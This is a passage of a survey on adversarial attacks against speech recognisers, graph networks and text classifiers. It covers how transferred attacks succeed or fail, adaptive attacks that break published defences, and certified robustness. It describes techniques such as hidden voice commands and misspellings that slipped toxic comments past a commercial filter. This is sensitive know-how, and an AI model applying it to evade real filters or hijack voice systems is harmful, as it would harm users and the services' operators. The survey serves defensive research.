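where ∇J is the target's own gradient, so the attack works only as far as the two models' gradients agree. The toy classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gave a wrong answer only when all three signs were right. If a surrogate had the wrong sign for the second weight, the attack would lower the score from 0.5 to 0.2, and the answer would still be "yes".

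The surrogate can be less accurate when the input is long. In the earlier example of a linear score with 16,000 equal weights, a surrogate that has the right sign for only 55% of the coordinates still achieves 0.55 − 0.45 = 10% of the largest possible shift, about 13 times as much as random noise of the same size. That may be enough to cause some error, but making the model output a chosen sentence probably requires a much more accurate surrogate, because the attacker has to control many outputs at once.

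Since Nettack, attacks on graph classifiers have relied on agreement between the surrogate model and the target, and they weaken when the two combine neighbours differently. Early evidence indicated that attacks hardly transfer between speech models.

### Recognisers trained alike

In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters. They picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on a surrogate copy for 1,000 steps, with 11 target phrases such as "open the door". They kept 17,243 adversarial examples, both quiet ones that the surrogate transcribed as the target phrase with low confidence and louder ones that it transcribed as the target with high confidence.

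None of the 17,243 examples produced its target phrase on another copy, and the phrase never appeared among the ten most probable transcripts. Many of the examples are successive versions of the same attack, so they are not independent trials, but they cover roughly 1,000 pairs of recording and phrase. A success rate of 1% per pair would have given about ten successes.

Copies trained from the same seed resisted transferred examples just as well. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics cards, which don't repeat a long calculation in exactly the same way, so two identical training runs end with different parameters. Examples made with projected gradient descent transferred no better than those made with Carlini and Wagner's method, even with changes of up to 5% and only high-confidence examples. The published count of 239,968 examples for that test leaves out another 64,293 for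 "open the door".

The researchers then made the task as easy as they could. Their target was the transcript that the recogniser ranked second or third most probable for a recording. For "Mary had a little lamb", the target might be "Mary belittled a lamb".

| Target | Quiet examples that transferred | Loud examples that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Second most probable transcript | 6.5% | 40% |
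| Third most probable transcript | 3.0% | 31% |

Most attacks on speech try to keep the perturbation as small as possible, which makes the adversarial example less likely to fool another model. A quiet perturbation moves the audio only just past the point where the surrogate's output changes, and that point differs slightly from one copy of the model to another.

### The reply

A second survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Yuxuan Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), disputed the conclusion that speech recognition itself prevents transfer, arguing that the failed examples were overfitted because they relied on peculiarities of one DeepSpeech model. Yuxuan Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of gradient attack on an early version of DeepSpeech, but made the sounds more robust to noise. They tried ten everyday commands, each hidden in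 a two-second clip of a song, and five transferred to at least one other system. The table shows how many of the 150 versions saved for each command worked.

| Command | Attacked version of DeepSpeech | Next version of DeepSpeech | A commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
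| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

The second and third columns count only sounds that had worked on the attacked version. For some of the other five commands, the systems recognized a fragment, such as "my home" from "navigate to my home".

These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was only about 4 to 12 dB, so the added sound had between a quarter and two-thirds of the song's amplitude. An attack also counted as a success if the command appeared anywhere in the service's five most probable transcripts, or in DeepSpeech's ten. The researchers saved a version every ten steps of a single run, so the 150 versions are closely related, and "five commands out of ten" is a better summary than the large counts.

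The table does support part of the reply, since two commands transferred to an unrelated commercial service but not to the next version of the same recogniser, so similarity between models can't be all that matters. Yuxuan Chen and colleagues also noticed that timing mattered. In a four-second clip, the attack stretched the word "weather" to about twice its normal length. Two-second clips gave timings closer to those of synthesised speech, and they transferred better. The sounds that transfer may be the ones that have come to resemble real speech. If so, some of these successes are closer to a command buried under music than to an adversarial example in the usual sense.

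### Which parts of a recogniser prevent transfer

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause of limited transfer by changing a recogniser one part at a time. On the full DeepSpeech, nothing they removed raised the transfer rate above zero, so they built much smaller recognisers, with about 250,000 parameters, that transcribed only the spoken digits one to nine. For each design, they trained five copies in the same way, attacked each copy with no cap on loudness, and counted how often the other copies gave the attacker's chosen answer.

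| Design | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Standard small recogniser | 42% |
| Pictures of digits in place of sound | 19% |
| Learned layers in place of the fixed frequency step | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip, in place of a character per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

The type of output had the largest effect on whether attacks transferred. When a recogniser assigns a character to every frame, the attack has to transfer at each frame. If each of 20 characters had an independent 90% chance of transferring, all 20 would transfer only 12% of the time. Attacks on images transferred less well than attacks on sound when the same kind of network read the images as one long list of numbers, so sound itself is not what prevents transfer.

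A digit recogniser is very different from a dictation system, and the parts of the design may interact in ways that changing one at a time can't reveal. But the results suggest that attacks should transfer better between recognisers without a fixed frequency step or recurrent layers, such as wav2vec 2.0.

### The effect of pretraining

Wav2vec 2.0 starts with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns to fill in hidden stretches of unlabelled speech from the sound around them. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on transcribed speech, then turns the network into a speech recogniser. HuBERT and Data2Vec are trained in the same two stages, but with different prediction tasks.

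In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) showed that attacks designed to produce a chosen sentence can transfer between such models. They altered 85 short recordings to lower the summed loss of two surrogates, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They ran each attack for 10,000 steps and used a third model to select which version to keep, which reduces overfitting to the first two. The added noise was far quieter than the sounds in songs, with an average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 30 dB.

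Twelve other models then transcribed the same 85 files. Success is 100% minus the word error rate (WER) against the attacker's sentence, so 50% means that roughly half the words matched.

| Target models | Match with the attacker's sentence | WER against the words spoken (capped at 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same audiobook speech as the surrogates | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other or more varied speech | 20% and 22% | 100% |
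| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–7.5% | 63–91% |

As the last row shows, the attack could not make the models without pretraining output its target sentence, but it still ruined most of their transcripts.

The twelve models differ in many ways, so Olivier and colleagues also trained two wav2vec 2.0 models from scratch, using only transcribed speech. They scored the match by character instead, on a scale where two unrelated sentences reach 15% to 20%. Attacks made on well-trained pretrained models scored 25% to 47% on other pretrained models and at most 11% on the two trained from scratch. The models trained from scratch were also much less accurate, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, because attacks still scored 43% on a pretrained model that was about as inaccurate after fine-tuning on only ten hours of transcripts.

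Pretraining isn't enough on its own. When the researchers switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the surrogate at each step, the attack converged faster on the surrogate but largely stopped transferring to other models. This may partly explain the earlier failures, since an attacker who only cares about one model has no reason to leave dropout on.

Olivier and colleagues suggest that a chosen sentence is much harder to transfer than an error because the more exactly an attack specifies the output, the more of the surrogate's features it relies on, and the more of those the target must share. They tested the first half of this idea in two ways. On an image classifier with ten classes, they specified the most probable wrong class, then the top two in order, then more. Success on the surrogate stayed above 95%, but transfer fell from over 30% to about chance. On five small speech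 recognisers trained without this pretraining, they tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript, and 18% of the attacks transferred.

The second half is more speculative. A recogniser trained only on transcripts can work using only some of the patterns in speech, and two recognisers may use different ones. A network trained to reconstruct the sound needs nearly all of them, so two such networks should share more of them. This is plausible, but Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap, and they say it would be difficult to measure.

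### From a public model to a private version of it

Many organisations fine-tune a public speech recogniser on their own recordings and keep the resulting model private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested how well keeping the model private protects it from attack. Their attacker has the public model's parameters but never queries the private model, and aims only to make the transcript wrong. The attacker may change each audio sample by at most about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square amplitude, which keeps the signal-to-noise ratio at 27 dB or higher.

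Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic to produce twelve private models. The attack raised the private models' average word error rate (WER) from 16.4% to 92.6%. The lowest WER under attack was 68.4%, for a large Whisper model fine-tuned on Polish. The same sounds produced an average WER of 136% on the public models, so fine-tuning weakened the attack, but the transcripts were still useless. They report that the vulnerability persists after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

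Their defence uses the fact that such an attacker can only follow the public model's gradient. By the approximation δ · ∇J, the private model is safe if its own gradient is nearly at right angles to the changes that the public model suggests. Ordinary adversarial training tries to make the private model insensitive in every direction, which is harder. The defence minimises

J(x) + 4 · J(x + δ) + 2.5 · D

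where J is the private model's loss for the correct transcript. D is the mean squared difference between the private model's internal features for the altered recording and the public model's features for the clean one. Half the time, on average, δ comes from the public model's gradient alone, and otherwise from a mixture of both models' gradients.

| Fine-tuning | WER, clean speech | WER, attack from the public model |
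|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| The new defence | 18.9% | 27.8% |

An attacker who knows about the defence can do better by fine-tuning a surrogate with the same procedure on their own data and attacking that instead, still without querying the target. On three of the models in Polish and Portuguese, this gave word error rates (WERs) of 37% to 49%, compared with 17% to 33% for attacks made with the public model. Mixing in the private model's gradient during training was meant to counter this attacker, and it helped, since training only on changes made with the public model's gradient left WERs of 49% to 63%.

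### Between wav2vec, HuBERT and Whisper

Two studies from June 2026 tested whether attacks transfer between models that aren't derived from one another. Xie and colleagues trained a network to disturb live speech, then tested it on recognisers it had not been trained against. With wav2vec 2.0 as the surrogate, the attack raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to between 9% and 19%, depending on how much speech the network received first. With HuBERT as the surrogate, wav2vec 2.0's error rate was between 4% and 12%. These effects are roughly half as large as those on the surrogate, or smaller, and the attack disturbs only three seconds of each recording.

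The transferred attacks had almost no effect on Whisper's "small" model. Even at an SNR of 20 dB, four variants all left the WER within about 1.5 percentage points of its clean value of 4%. Xie and colleagues point out that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged stretch, that it was trained on 680,000 hours of labelled speech, and that its input is frequencies, while the other two models take the raw waveform. Any of these could be the reason, but the experiment can't separate them because Whisper differs from the other models in all three.

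Liao and colleagues went the other way, from Whisper to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and got much further. Their attack changes a recording's features instead of its waveform:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ at most about a tenth of ‖E(x)‖

E is WavLM, another self-supervised speech model, and V is a vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound. The backward pass runs from the loss of Whisper's "small" model through the vocoder to δ. After 50 steps, the altered speech had a word error rate (WER) of 75% on Whisper's "small" model, 53% on its "large" model, 42% on wav2vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT. When the researchers rebuilt the speech without the attack loss, the WER was only 6.6%, so the rebuilding itself did not cause the high error rates. Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered recordings had a WER of 5.5%.

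Most of the conventional waveform attacks that Liao and colleagues made on the same surrogate hardly affected the other two recognisers. Across the two studies, then, waveform attacks transferred poorly between Whisper and the wav2vec family in either direction.

The feature attack is harder to interpret. Liao and colleagues matched the attacks only by automatic quality scores, so the feature attack may have made larger changes. It also used a second model, WavLM, which belongs to the same self-supervised family as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. If such models share features, as Olivier and colleagues suspect, changing WavLM's features would tend to disturb the others too. Testing the attack with an encoder from outside that family would show how much this matters.

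### Goal, ancestry and architecture

The studies used different recordings, budgets and numbers of steps, so comparing their main results can't show why some attacks transferred and others didn't. Olivier and Raj provide a better comparison because they ran the same two attacks on several pairs of models. An untargeted attack succeeds when the word error rate (WER) against the spoken words is high, and a targeted attack succeeds when the WER against the attacker's sentence is low.

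| Surrogate → target | Untargeted: WER against spoken words | Targeted: WER against attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent → recurrent, sharing an encoder | 121% | 86% |
| Recurrent → Transformer | 34% | 108% |
| Transformer → recurrent | 14% | 96% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base → base, same pretrained encoder | 80% and 84% | 48% and 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base → large | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large → base | 37% | 63% |

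The fourth row shows the results of attacks in both directions between two models fine-tuned on different amounts of speech. Every target model had a word error rate (WER) below 7% on clean speech.

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the attacker's goal. In the first row, where the two recognisers share an encoder, the untargeted attack destroyed the transcript but the targeted one failed almost completely. Abdullah and colleagues tried to make the recogniser output an exact sentence and never succeeded, whereas all three studies from 2026 counted any transcription error as a success. The 2026 results therefore don't show that an attacker could make a private recogniser write a chosen command.

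Attacks also transfer better between models with shared pretraining. Untargeted attacks did about twice as much damage between wav2vec models with the same pretrained encoder as between those with different ones, although the second group also differed in size. Olivier and Raj also attacked the pretrained base encoder directly, pushing its features away from their clean values without using any transcript. At an SNR of 30 dB, this raised the WER of the two recognisers fine-tuned from that encoder from 6% to 29% and from 4% to 49%. The WER of the large wav2vec model, which was pretrained separately, rose only from 2.9% to 3.4%. This resolves most of the apparent conflict between the results on Whisper. Nafez and colleagues attacked fine-tuned versions of Whisper using examples computed on Whisper itself, while Xie and colleagues attacked Whisper using examples computed on a model that shares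 no parameters with it.

The evidence on architecture is weaker. The four models without self-supervised pretraining got most words wrong under attacks made on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, even though the perturbations, at an SNR of 30 dB, were quieter than those Whisper withstood. But Olivier and colleagues used 10,000 steps on each recording, whereas the network that Xie and colleagues trained generates its perturbation in a single pass, from only part of the speech. Whisper may therefore have resisted partly because the attack was weak, so it would be premature to treat the difference in architecture as a barrier.

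### A network that imitates HotFlip

Transfer also works for text, and the attacker can do without gradients once a second network has been trained. HotFlip attacks each text from scratch, reusing nothing from earlier ones. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the changes HotFlip would make.

They first trained their own classifier to recognise toxic comments, using 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. They then ran HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in that training data, replacing characters until the classifier gave "toxic" a probability below 15%. Each replacement became a training example, with the text before the change as the input and the position and new character as the answer. The largest training set built this way had 64,000 examples.

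The resulting network, DistFlip, reads the text in both directions and outputs a probability for each position and, at each position, a probability for each possible new character. The attacker makes the most probable replacement, feeds the new text back in and repeats. One replacement takes 12 milliseconds.

| Method | Average replacements per comment | Time per comment, relative to the best DistFlip |
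|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, with extra checking of the true loss | 3.2 | 108 |
| HotFlip, beam width 10 | 4.5 | 39 |
| HotFlip, beam width 5 | 4.6 | 19 |
| DistFlip, best version | 5.05 | 1 |
| Random position and character | 56 | – |

The best version of DistFlip learned from the slow HotFlip in the first row, which uses gradients to make a shortlist and then runs the classifier on the candidates. The attacker needs this slow search only during preparation. About 15% of the comments consist mostly of repeated swear words and need many changes. For the rest, DistFlip needed fewer than two replacements per comment on average.

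Gil and colleagues then tried it on a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity and whose model is not public. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer classified them as toxic, which took five replacements on average, before submitting them to the service. The service's average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and the label changed from "toxic" to "uncertain" or "non-toxic" for 42% of the comments. Since the service labels scores between 0.3 and 0.7 "uncertain", some of these label changes may reflect only small drops in score. In a separate test, five annotators judged 87.6% of altered toxic comments to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

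The attack depended on the gradients of a classifier trained for the same task, although it used no gradients when it altered the comments and did not query the service while preparing them. It is uncertain how much those gradients contributed to the attack's success against the service. Random replacements were far less effective on the researchers' own classifier, but the test on the service had no such control. If the service fails to detect misspelled insults in general, a cruder attack would also have succeeded.

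The result is also a poor guide to current text classifiers, most of which read subword tokens. If the target's tokeniser splits a misspelling differently from the surrogate's, the surrogate's gradients are computed for an input that the target never receives. But almost any tokeniser breaks a misspelled insult into unfamiliar pieces, which might reduce both models' accuracy whichever letter the attacker picked. An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing gradient-chosen misspellings with random ones in the same words, on pairs of classifiers with the same tokeniser and with different ones.

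## Defences tested by fully informed attackers, and proofs of robustness

Few real attackers know a model's parameters, training data and defences, but testing a defence against one who does can give a tighter upper limit on its robustness. Suppose a network classifies 100 nodes correctly, and an attack within the budget changes its answer for 20 of them. The network is then robust on at most 80 nodes, because a better attack might change more answers. If an attacker who knows the parameters changes 60, the limit drops to 40. A weak attack leaves the limit high, so a poor defence can look good.

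Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) report in *RS-Del* that, months before a 2018 conference took place, other researchers had defeated six of nine image-classifier defences accepted there. Thirteen more defences were defeated soon afterwards.

### Seven graph defences

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Felix Mujkanovic and colleagues found the same problem in graph research. They classified 49 published defences by whether each changes the graph, the training or the architecture. Before running any experiments, they picked seven, usually the most cited of each kind.

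| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes links between nodes that share too few features |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training |
| GRAND | Randomly drops features and trains for consistent answers |
| GNNGuard | Reduces the weight of links between dissimilar nodes |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as bell curves and reduces the weight of uncertain features |
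| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median |

Researchers had usually tested such defences by running Nettack or Metattack on an undefended surrogate and giving the altered graph to the defended network. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead designed adaptive attacks for each defence, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the model, the data and the defence. They left out adversarial training, partly because an attack on its training procedure would take too much computation.

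They used Cora-ML and Citeseer, and attacked both before and after training. The budget was up to 15% of the graph's links when they attacked all the test nodes together, and up to twice the target's number of links when they attacked single nodes. Each split had 120 single-node targets, with between 1 and 25 links each. They ran several attacks and kept the strongest result at each budget. To be fair to the defences, they also tuned the settings of each defence and of an ordinary GCN to resist these attacks.

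They scored each result by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links, since below that level the owner would do better to use that classifier instead. The adaptive attacks lowered this score by 40% on average compared with the usual tests. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. The crude baseline in the 2026 benchmark later fooled GRAND on most targets.

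SVD-GCN did worst, with its accuracy falling to 24% in one of the four settings and 9% in another. Those figures are for one set of budgets, in which Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed changes to 5% of the links after training, 2.5% before training, or as many links as a single target had.

The strongest attack on a single node was usually a brute-force search that used no gradients. It tries every flip at the target or its neighbours, runs the defended network each time and keeps the most damaging flip. On the version of Cora-ML tested, which has 2,485 nodes, a target with four neighbours needs about 12,400 runs per flip. An outsider who can see the model's scores could do the same with enough queries, so for single nodes the main benefit of owning the model is being able to run it freely. Gradient attacks were strongest against the whole test set, where there are too many combinations of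 flips to try them all.

Attacks designed for one defence, especially ProGNN, sometimes transferred well to others. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs so that other researchers could quickly test new defences. They warn that passing this test is not enough to show that a defence is robust, since SVD-GCN would have partly passed a test that used only the graphs made for the other defences.

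### How a defence can hide its gradient

Suppose the owner of the toy classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) defends it by rounding every input to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. A tiny change to an input now almost never changes the score, so the slopes are almost always zero and a gradient attack can't use them to choose how to change the input. But rounding leaves the old adversarial example, (0, 0.3, 0.2), unchanged, so the classifier still gives the wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out of the backward pass and recover the useful slopes, much as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression.

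SVD-GCN's gradient is erratic rather than zero. The defence uses singular value decomposition to split the adjacency matrix into patterns of links, then keeps only the strongest patterns because Nettack's changes mostly affect the weaker ones. Nettack therefore uses much of its budget on links that the defence filters out. A direct gradient attack does little better, because a small change to the graph can greatly change the patterns, which makes the gradient unstable.

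During the attack, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the filter with an approximation:

filter(A + D) ≈ filter(A) + D ∘ W

A is the original adjacency matrix and D holds the attacker's changes. The symbol ∘ multiplies each change by its own weight in W, which estimates how much of the change will get through the filter. To find a link's weight, the researchers score each of its two nodes by how well the retained patterns can represent a change there, and average the scores. If one link has a slope of 2 and a weight of 0.1, and another has a slope of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8, the attacker should choose the second, because its slope times its weight is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the first. The researchers then tested the chosen links on the complete defence. Links to nodes that already had many links were particularly effective.

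The first working version of this attack took about three days to develop. The attack on Jaccard-GCN took half an hour, because the attacker only has to avoid links that the filter would remove. Attacks on other defences needed more adjustment. Some changes made for ProGNN worked only if the network was trained from the same random seed, so the researchers computed the attack on several copies with different seeds.

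### Newer tests of speech and text defences

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) applies adaptive attacks to systems that decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. The defences try to clean up a recording before the verifier processes it. The attack takes 50 gradient steps against the defence and the verifier together. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Guessing would give 50%.

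| Defence | Equal error rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| None | 69.35% |
| Random noise | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 10.40% |
| PnP-Gaussian, a proposed method | 53.30% |
| PnP-Diff-2, another proposed method | 9.35% |

Random noise protected the verifier poorly. Examples made against the noise defence gave an error rate of only 2.4% when the noise was removed, so a test without the defence would have missed most of the errors. The figures for AudioPure and PnP-Diff-2 are much better, but they are only lower bounds on the error rate an attacker could cause. AudioPure uses a diffusion model, which removes noise in random steps that are hard to backpropagate through, and a stronger attack might raise the error rate.

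AudioPure did much worse against another attack in a test on speech recognition. Liao and colleagues added several defences to Whisper's "small" model and attacked it with examples computed on the undefended version. The table shows word error rates (WERs) on English speech. "Variant" is projected gradient descent that also uses neighbouring gradients, and "Feature attack" changes internal features and rebuilds the sound.

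| Defence | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Variant | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, four versions | 6% | 8–10% | 30–39% | 67–71% |
| Low-pass filter | 6% | 16% | 42% | 68% |
| WaveGuard | 7% | 15% | 55% | 57% |
| AudioPure | 6% | 8% | 42% | 71% |
| PVP Vote | 5% | 46% | 78% | 79% |

Someone who tested AudioPure only with projected gradient descent would conclude that it nearly solves the problem. An adaptive attacker could presumably do even more damage. The last column is an unfair test of adversarial training because the feature attack isn't bound by the per-sample limit that such training usually assumes, and a defence can work within its intended limit but fail outside it.

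An older experiment by Żelasko and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. They trained DeepSpeech 2 on noisy speech and put a vocoder in front of it to rebuild each recording from a summary of its frequencies. With changes of at most 0.01 per sample, projected gradient descent gave a WER of 32%, compared with 97.5% on the undefended recogniser. When the backward pass also went through the vocoder, the WER rose to 77%. For the longer targeted attack, the same step raised the WER from 37% to 98%, but the attack still couldn't produce the chosen sentence. The defence therefore protected against a chosen output much better than against a ruined transcript. They ran the attack through the vocoder only on DeepSpeech 2, the smaller of their two recognisers, because it required so much computation.

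Knowledge of the defence also helped the attacker in *TransferBreaker*, and HotFlip's adversarial training failed against a more careful attack than the one used in training. For text, robustness can sometimes be measured exactly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried every possible single-character edit on four collections of text, which for AG's News meant up to 85,686 altered versions of one item. The true robustness of their small convolutional classifiers was never more than 0.17 percentage points below the upper limit from Charmer, the query-only attack. With one edit allowed, full access to these classifiers would therefore have given an attacker almost no advantage over sending queries alone.

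### Guarantees from random noise

A certificate proves that no change to an input up to a certain size can alter the model's answer, however much the attacker knows. The share of inputs that certificates cover is therefore a lower limit on the model's robustness, and the share that survives the strongest attack tried is an upper limit.

Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for almost any classifier, because it treats the classifier as a sealed box. The owner makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the majority answer has probability p, no change with an L2 size below

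R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter that answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. It converts p into a number of standard deviations, and is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 2.33 at p = 0.99.

The guarantee works because a small change to the recording only slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. In the worst case, a change of L2 size d lowers the majority's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, a change of size 0.01 leaves the probability at least about 91%. It can't fall to 50% until the change reaches 0.01 × 2.33, or about 0.023.

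That radius is very small for sound. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over the 16,000 samples of a one-second recording, each sample can change by 0.023/√16,000, or about 0.00018 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is −75 dB relative to full scale, or six units in 16-bit audio. The radius is the same for a ten-second recording, so each sample can change by only about 0.00006.

The next table compares this with the attacks that Żelasko and colleagues ran on undefended recognisers. The second column shows the largest L2 size that each limit allows in one second of audio.

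| Largest change per sample | L2 size in one second | WER, DeepSpeech 2 | WER, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| 0.0001 | 0.013 | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 46.4% | 7.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 97.5% | 22.6% |

The radius of 0.023 covers the first of these attacks but is less than a fifth of what the second allows. The comparison makes the certificate look stronger than it usually would be, because most real recordings last longer than a second and so give the attacker more samples to change. The quiet attack on speaker recognition by Chen and colleagues, which needed only the model's scores, could change each sample by up to 0.002, about eleven times what the radius allows when spread evenly across the samples.

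More noise gives a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. Noise of 0.01 raised DeepSpeech 2's WER on clean speech from 10.9% to 20.9%, or to 14.7% after training with noise. Noise of 0.1 would make the radius ten times larger, but it raised both recognisers' WER above 70%. Raising the majority's probability p from 0.99 to 0.9999 helps less, enlarging the radius by only 60%.

A probability of 0.99 is also optimistic for dictation, where the model may transcribe different noisy copies as slightly different sentences, and none may have a majority. The calculation suits tasks with a few fixed answers, such as identifying a speaker or a single command. Even there, the owner can only estimate p. To be 99% sure that p is at least 0.99, they need the model to give the same answer for all of 459 noisy copies. The certificate then has at most a 1% chance of being wrong.

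### Guarantees against edits to text

Gaussian noise cannot be added to characters, so Huang and colleagues delete each character with probability q, classify many of the shortened copies and take a majority vote. Although the noise consists only of deletions, the guarantee also covers insertions and substitutions.

Suppose an attacker replaces r characters. With probability qʳ, the noise deletes all of them, and the shortened copy could equally well have come from the original text. If the right answer had probability p on the original, it must still have a probability of at least

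p − 1 + qʳ

on the altered text. With two classes and no preference between them, the answer is safe as long as this is at least one half. For q = 0.99 and p = 0.99, that holds for up to 66 edits.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where a classifier reads a program as a sequence of bytes. When they deleted 99.5% of the bytes, the classifier was still 96.5% accurate, compared with 98.9% without the defence, and the median certified distance was 137 bytes. At this deletion rate, the formula can't give more than 138 even if every copy gets the same answer, so certifying a larger distance would require deleting more bytes. In the median case, the certified distance is about 0.06% of the file size. Four of the six published attacks they tried went well beyond the distances they could certify. The defence still made several attacks less successful, but the proof doesn't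 guarantee this.

The method works on programs because the half a per cent of a large file that it keeps can still be informative, but a news item is much shorter. To certify the eight or so edits that HotFlip makes in a 200-character item, the method would have to delete nearly 92% of the text and classify the item from the remaining 17 or so characters. Certifying even one edit requires deleting at least half the text.

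Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove robustness without using random noise. They prove a limit on how much one edit can change the margin between two classes, then divide the margin by that limit to find how many edits the classifier can withstand. If the margin is 2.3 and one edit can change it by at most 1, no two edits can change the answer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such bounds, describes the method in its discussion of language models.

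They calculate G by multiplying the limits on how much each layer can amplify a change. The limit for the first layer, for example, is the length of the longest character embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger. During training, they divide each layer's output by its limit, so that G is at most 1. On sentences from film reviews, an ordinarily trained classifier was 87% accurate, but its G was about 129 and the method couldn't certify any of its answers. Dividing by the limits during training reduced accuracy to 67%, and the method could then certify 7% of sentences against one edit.

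The next table shows the share of texts that these classifiers labelled correctly and that passed each test, using the version with the best certificate on two edits. Charmer's figures are upper limits and the certified figures are lower limits for the same models.

| Texts | No edits | One edit: Charmer | One edit: certified | Two edits: Charmer | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
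| AG's News | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 69.6% | 61.2% | 28.7% | 52.2% | 6.8% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

The exhaustive test showed that Charmer's limits for one edit are almost exact, so nearly all of that gap comes from the certificate underestimating robustness. For two edits, nobody knows where in the gap the true value lies. The fake-news result is encouraging but comes from only 50 texts. Certifying a text takes under a hundredth of a second on AG's News, while trying every possible one-edit change takes about half a minute. The proofs cover small convolutional classifiers but don't extend to Transformers or to tokenisers, which most current text classifiers use.

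### Guarantees against changed links

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, adapted smoothing to graphs by randomly adding and removing links. Real graphs have far more unlinked pairs of nodes than linked ones, so flipping both with the same probability ruins the graph. On Cora-ML, flipping every pair with a probability of 1% would give each node about 28 random links, while the average node has six real ones. They therefore use one probability for removing links and a much lower one for adding them.

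The simplest version only removes links. Suppose it removes each link with a probability of 0.6, and the classifier gives a node the right class on 99% of the resulting graphs. If an attacker adds one link, the noise removes it 60% of the time and leaves a graph that could have come from the original. The right class then has a probability of at least 0.6 × 0.99 = 59%, so it keeps its majority. With two added links, the same calculation gives 36%, which is too low to guarantee a majority.

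The guarantee is stronger if the attacker removes links. For any seven links in the original graph, the noise removes all seven 2.8% of the time. Even if all the wrong answers, 1% of the total, fell in those cases, only 36% of the answers there would be wrong, so the right class would still have a majority. With eight links, the wrong answers could make up 60%. In this example, the classifier is certifiably safe from seven removals but only one addition.

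Bojchevski and colleagues also found that added links were the hardest changes to certify against, and attackers mostly add links. Nettack needed about three changes on average to make its surrogate misclassify a node in Cora-ML. Bojchevski's team concluded that none of the networks they tested was really robust, especially to changes in the links. In a test on node features, using separate probabilities raised the average certified number of removals from 2 to 10 and of additions from 2 to 3.4. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), certificates for graphs still cover only restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets.

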